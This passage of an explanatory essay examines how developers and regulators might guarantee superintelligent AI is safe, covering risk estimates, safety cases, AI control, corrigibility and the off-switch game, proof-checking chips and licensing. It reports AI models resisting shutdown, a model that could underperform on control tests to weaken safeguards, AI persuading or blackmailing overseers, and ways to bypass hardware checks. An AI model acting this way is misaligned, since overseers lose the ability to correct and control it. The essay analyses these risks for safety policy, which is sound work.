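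Price adds that those who dismiss the danger have the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing a real danger would be much worse than worrying about an imaginary one. One objection is that people could then block anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that this worry concerns tiny probabilities, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are not tiny.

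In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up mathematical research after winning a Fields Medal, partly out of fear of extinction. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

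Tegmark and the students want developers to calculate the risk rather than guess it. They call the probability that a superintelligent system escapes human control the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they call apocryphal, Compton supported the first atomic bomb test because he and his colleagues had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. Press accounts have given one in three million, and according to an account from the research centre CSET, the physicist Enrico Fermi may have thought it was as high as 10%. Because these figures differ so much, the story is a poor guide to how much risk people should accept, but it does support doing the calculation first and letting others check it.

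Their paper does not propose an acceptable value for the constant. They suggest estimating it from more realistic versions of the games above, and also measuring how often a failure could occur, since even a small risk adds up when it recurs.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the developer does produce a calculation, and it puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

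P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is nearly all of the total risk. Lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore barely change the total.

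Neither assumption is especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. The remaining risk of one in 100 is about what Hubinger's estimate implies for a single year.

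Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in an argument can mean the true risk is lower than estimated, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves very little room for the true risk to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. A claim that disaster is impossible has the same problem, because it depends on the argument being sound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but it is hard to imagine being that sure that any argument is sound, or even that the number was copied correctly.

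Ord and colleagues divide a sound argument into three parts, an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Better proofs help only a little when the model is the part most likely to be wrong. Suppose the theory and the calculations each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the model has a one in 100 chance. The whole argument then has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed. A perfect proof checker would remove the errors in calculation, but that lowers the chance only to about 1.1%. Most of the risk is that the model left out something like the vapour, which a proof checker can't detect.

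If a flaw in the developer's argument would mean a risk of one in 100, the argument must have less than a one in a million chance of being flawed to get the risk below Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million. Retraction rates give no evidence that people write arguments that reliable. A second argument could help. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 90 million.

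But the Knight and Leveson experiment is a reason to be cautious about that kind of multiplication. Two safety arguments for the steel plant might use different proofs but take their list of chemicals from the same textbook. If one argument is about the system's goals, an argument from physics, such as the limit on heat from a single power cable, would be more independent of it than a second proof about the same controller.

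The developer can also reduce the risk that remains if the safety argument is wrong. Given the same flawed argument, a system with ten slow robots inside a fence is far less dangerous than one with a million robots.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole argument that a system is safe, so that the regulator can look for flaws. It splits the main safety claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a proof, a test or some other evidence. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

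For the warehouse, the top claim might be that the risk of a collision is at most one in a million per shift. It would rest on the proof about braking, measurements of the brakes, three million shifts of sensor data, and evidence that the floor stays dry and nobody runs. The evidence about the floor and running is probably the weakest, and a safety case makes that fairly easy to see. For example, an inspector could ask what happens at the end of a shift, when people hurry to catch a bus.

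In a safety case for an advanced AI model, the developer can argue that the model isn't capable of serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Google DeepMind researchers made the first kind of argument in 2025. They published 16 tests of whether a model could evade oversight or reason about its own situation, and argued that a model that did badly on them almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. This argument is sensible for a weak model, but it stops holding as models improve, and by definition it can't be made for a superintelligent one.

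In a 2025 report, Anthropic combined several arguments to conclude that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work was very low but not completely negligible. That may well have been right, but "very low" isn't a number, so a regulator couldn't compare it with one in 100 million. The report also covered only a model that acts through computers, so it doesn't help assess risks to aquifers or insects.

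In November 2026 METR, an outside evaluation organisation, wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speed-up matters because it shortens the time until any argument based on what a model can't do stops being true.

The argument from safeguards, which researchers call AI control, is more promising because it doesn't require the developer to know the model's goals. The developer assumes the model is hostile. People or another model then try to get past the safeguards, and the developer argues that the real model would do no better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Tomek Korbak and colleagues have worked out how to structure such an argument, but that nobody has yet demonstrated one for a powerful system that may be misaligned. It also found no documented example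 of an AI company applying the proposed methods for overseeing more capable systems to its products.

The difficult step is showing that a superintelligent system would do no better against the safeguards than the attackers in the test. Human attackers are by definition worse than the system at nearly everything that would help it get past the safeguards. If another superintelligent system plays the attacker, the developer has to rely on it to attack as well as it can, but a system whose goals were easier to achieve with weak safeguards would have a reason to underperform.

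## Designs and institutions that would make a guarantee easier

If nobody can show that safeguards would hold against a superintelligent system that tried to break them, the developer could build a system that needs less guarding. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide dangerous agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals, meaning that the system prefers some states of the world to others. The system that runs the factories has all three. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most of the ways this could happen.

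### Systems that only answer questions

Bengio's Scientist AI, which would also supply the guardrail that estimates harm, is meant to have intelligence but no goals. It can only output the probability that a statement is true. At the steel plant, an engineer could ask how likely a new additive is to make anyone ill within 20 years, and then decide whether to use it. The AI wouldn't send commands to machines, so the developer wouldn't have to guarantee that those commands were safe. But people would have to think of the right questions and act on the answers themselves, at human speed.

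Language models learn by continuing text that people wrote, and Bengio and colleagues think the models can pick up human drives this way, including self-preservation. Their Scientist AI would learn to explain the text instead. In the 2026 version, they turn a sentence such as "this dust is harmless" into a record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The system then estimates separately whether the dust is harmless. It also starts afresh with each question, so it has no memory in which to carry a plan from one answer to the next.

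A system's answers can still change the world. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money there and the bank survives. A system trained only for accuracy could give either answer, since both would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer has no influence on the world, and having a second copy of the system judge whether the answer is safe to release. This should work for questions about chemistry, but it works less well for forecasts of what people will do, because people will in fact read the forecasts.

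Users are a bigger problem. Someone could ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have a robot do it, report the result and ask again. This would turn a system that has no goals into an agent. Bengio and colleagues discuss this danger and the danger of users asking for help with a bioweapon, and they accept that technical solutions alone can't remove either.

Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that companies have a strong reason to build agents, because customers want them. His team's proof doesn't yet cover several interacting predictors or the agent he hopes to build on the predictor. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but training a version of the predictor as large as the leading models would cost billions.

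*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats the Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls. Those controls matter because the Scientist AI can still be wrong without being deceptive.

### Systems with one job

A developer could limit the system's intelligence instead. A system whose knowledge is limited to furnace temperatures can't design a virus, and a world model for it can leave out nearly everything beyond the furnace. Bengio and colleagues suggest training such systems on limited data, or extracting them from a more general system, and restricting their actions to one domain.

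A narrow system can't cope with surprises outside its field, and it isn't superintelligent, so a guarantee for it would not cover the system the regulator asked about. These limits may matter less in manufacturing. If Drexler is right that mass production relies mainly on simple, specialised machines, many narrow systems could run most of it.

Narrow systems can still be dangerous, though. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that a drug-design program, when set to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The program needed no information about politics or robots to do this.

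Narrow systems can also do harm together, even if each stays within its limits. One might order the ore, another mix the additives and a third run the pumps, and together they could empty the aquifer. Bengio and colleagues warn that such systems could also collude. So although each controller would be easier to verify, the developer would still need a specification and a world model for the whole plant.

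### Machines that can't multiply alone

Much of the danger to the biosphere comes from machines that build more machines. In his 2000 paper on ecophagy, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, meaning machines that forage for materials and copy themselves unaided, but he exempted computer simulations. He also pointed to a safer design, the "broadcast architecture", in which machines don't carry their own building plans. A central computer sends them each instruction, so they can't keep multiplying without its signal.

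The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, first drew up guidelines for self-replicating machines in 1999. Their main principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment. One way to ensure this is to make them depend on a fuel or component (a "vitamin") that doesn't exist in nature. The guidelines also recommend encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A mutant would then be useless instead of slightly different, so selection would have no inherited differences to act on.

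For factory robots, the vitamin could be a controller chip that only people make. If people made 10,000 a month, going from one million robots to eight billion would take about 67,000 years, compared with 13 years at one doubling a year. Growth that slow would give people time to notice damage such as a poisoned river. But it would also eliminate most of the wealth that makes self-replicating industry attractive, and a rival without the restriction would soon have far more robots.

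Biologists use the same method when they breed dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that any that escape the laboratory die. Bacteria can't work out how to make the chemical, but a superintelligent system might well work out how to make the chip, or persuade people to make more of them. The restriction therefore protects much better against accidents and evolution than against a plan by the system. It also doesn't limit the harm that a fixed number of machines can do.

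### Systems that accept being switched off

People could accept weaker guarantees of all these kinds if they could always stop a machine that went wrong. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. The company still has to find a way to make a model follow the code.

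It is also difficult, in theory, to design a system that neither resists being switched off nor seeks it. If a system expects 100 points for continuing to make steel and none if people switch it off, it has a reason to stop them. If the developer offers 120 points for being switched off, the system has a reason to provoke people into doing it. The obvious compromise is to give the system exactly as many points as it expects to lose, so that it has no reason to prevent or provoke the shutdown.

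In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues found that making a system indifferent to being switched off isn't enough, because the system then has no reason to keep the switch working. If maintaining the switch's cable lowers its score by one point a year, the system won't maintain it. It also has no reason to fit a switch to the next factory it builds.

Stuart Russell favours a system that is unsure what people want and treats an attempt to switch it off as information. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to people with probability p, and −10 otherwise, while switching the system off is worth 0. If the system simply goes ahead, it can expect 20p − 10. If it lets a person decide, and that person decides wrongly with probability e, it can expect 10p − 10e. Letting the person decide is better only if

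e < 1 − p

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) found that the surer a system is of its plan, the less reason it has to defer to a human. For example, a system that is 60% sure should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99.9% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions. This is awkward for the developer, because a superintelligent system would often have good reason to be surer than we are, and it might be just as sure when it was wrong.

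These results are about idealised systems, and training might produce a model that accepts shutdown out of something more like habit. But Bengio and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which AI models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks.

Even a system that does not resist shutdown may be hard to switch off safely. Steel solidifies in a furnace that loses power, and a hospital may depend on the same system for electricity. The developer would have to maintain other ways of doing this work, and keep people who know how to do it, which would use up some of the savings from automation.

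### Hardware that demands a proof

An off switch would be more reliable if it didn't depend on what the system wanted. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose chips that refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof that it obeys the rules. The computer scientist George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in 1998 for simpler properties. For the steel plant, it could work like this:

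1. People write the rules, with help from AI.
2. A neural network learns how to run the plant.
3. AI tools extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, because the network itself is too messy to verify.
4. An AI system proves that the program obeys the rules and attaches the proof.
5. The chip checks the proof before it runs the program. No AI may write or change the checker.
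6. Chips in the pumps and robots check that each command complies with the rules before they carry it out.

The third step is the least developed. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool converted the network's learned algorithm into Python code, and a verification program then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. But addition takes only a few lines of code, and running a steel plant would take vastly more.

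If the whole scheme worked, the regulator wouldn't have to trust the AI's goals or its owner's. A terrorist who wanted to spread a virus couldn't use the DNA machine, the drones or the computers to do it. The chips could also require a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire, so a regulator could switch off every system that needed the tokens by no longer issuing them. But the scheme would also block useful programs that had no proof. Tegmark and Omohundro think survival would justify enormous expense, and ask whether it is worth $1 trillion or even $50 trillion.

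They also argue from a theorem of Gödel's that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a powerful AI may find. That follows for a mathematical description of the computer, but the real computer is also a physical object that an attacker can open with a drill.

Sensors for heat, pressure, radiation and movement could detect tampering, and the chip could then erase its secret keys. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an attacker could exploit this by triggering the sensors on purpose to disable the machines. A flaw introduced at the chip factory would be harder to notice. They give the example of a hidden capacitor that charges up when a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. Flaws can also be accidental, like the serious one in AMD processors that researchers revealed in 2024 and that went back to 2006. A system with robots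 could also bypass the chip by connecting a motor directly to a battery.

The chips would enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. They would have kept the steel plant within its emission limits while the aquifer emptied. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody yet knows how to specify "don't harm humans" formally, and want to start with easier rules, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. To correct mistakes, they suggest a second layer of rules that sets out, for example, how people vote on changes to the first. But they also expect that a powerful AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and the voters would be obvious targets.

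Equipment from outside the scheme is probably the most serious gap, and ARIA's gatekeeper had the same limitation. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard that binds every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware, but chips already in use could still run any software. Such a standard is more realistic today, while so few companies can make the most advanced chips, than it would be once robots could build chip factories. After that, one factory outside the scheme could equip a system that obeyed none of the rules.

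### Who would check the guarantee

Nobody may operate a nuclear power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at each plant. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an airliner and then each aircraft. In both cases the company has to convince the regulator that its machine is safe before it can go into service.

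This burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the answer. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the regulator did not object in time. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required the regulator's explicit approval. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same for AI, with the responsibility on whoever sells or deploys it. The steel plant would then have to keep its untested vapour in the laboratory until the developer proved it safe, whereas it could release the vapour until people fell ill if the regulator had to prove harm.

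The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to wait for approval before they release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers companies' internal tests. With a superintelligent system, those tests might be the most dangerous stage.

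In the Paris Call of November 2026, developers commit to having ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agree to support outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, which leaves much open to dispute. The Dutch government's page lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies, and reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

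| | Approval before use | Numerical risk target | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | Required | Yes | Government inspectors at every plant |
| US airliners | Required | Yes | Government, with some work by the maker's staff |
| Most capable AI models in the EU | Not required | No | The Commission may evaluate a model |
| Paris Call | Not required | No | "Where appropriate" |

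The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Outside evaluators of a superintelligent system would need access to the version the company uses internally and to its records of failures, as well as an income that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. A public body should set the risk limit before it sees the developer's figure, or it may set the limit at whatever level of risk the developer has reached.

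Reactor licensing also works because a reactor hardly changes for decades. If an AI system changes every week, a licence for last week's version gives little assurance about the current one, unless the licence covers a fixed part such as the filter or the proof checker.

A licence for one developer protects the public only if the others need one too. Suppose nine developers each keep the yearly risk of extinction to one in 100 million, and a tenth developer runs a risk of 1%. The total is still about 1%, and would barely change if the first nine became even safer. Bengio therefore proposes a treaty, initially among a group of countries, committing them to develop advanced AI safely, never use it to dominate others, and share the benefits.

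### Prohibition until there is agreement

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The ban would apply to every developer and cover development as well as release, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping its system in the laboratory. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign.

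Scientific consensus is a lower standard than proof, since a good argument from evidence could be enough for scientists to agree. But the statement doesn't explain who would judge the consensus, or at what point an AI system becomes too capable to develop. Inspectors could watch chip factories and large data centres, but that would get harder over time as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less hardware.

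One objection to a temporary ban is that it would become permanent if the assurance of safety never came. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe artificial general intelligence is feasible. Scientists might also need to build and study fairly advanced systems before they could agree on safety. Whoever enforced a worldwide ban would need great power, perhaps including sole control of the most advanced research. Bengio, who wants strong international rules, now thinks a small group seizing power through AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.

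Waiting also means that people die whom a safe superintelligent system could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If such a system would prevent half of these deaths, which is an optimistic assumption, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a year's delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about four points. That is possible if the risk is around 10%, but only if people use the time to make the technology safer. Also counting other species and everyone who would be born later would strengthen the case for waiting.

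Strict safety standards can do harm when they apply to only one technology. Per unit of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. Where strict rules for reactors led utilities to burn more coal, those rules probably caused deaths. Similarly, if only careful AI developers wait, a careless one may build superintelligence first. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but a much weaker one against a ban that everyone obeys.

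Delaying superintelligence doesn't require giving up AI. Narrow systems and honest predictors could find some of the medicines a superintelligence would find, and every life they saved would reduce the harm from delay. Bengio's most urgent request is that companies not design the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust, which is much narrower than a complete ban. This would keep people involved at the step where they might otherwise lose the ability to check what they are building. But companies do that work in private, so inspectors would need access to the laboratories as well as to the finished models.
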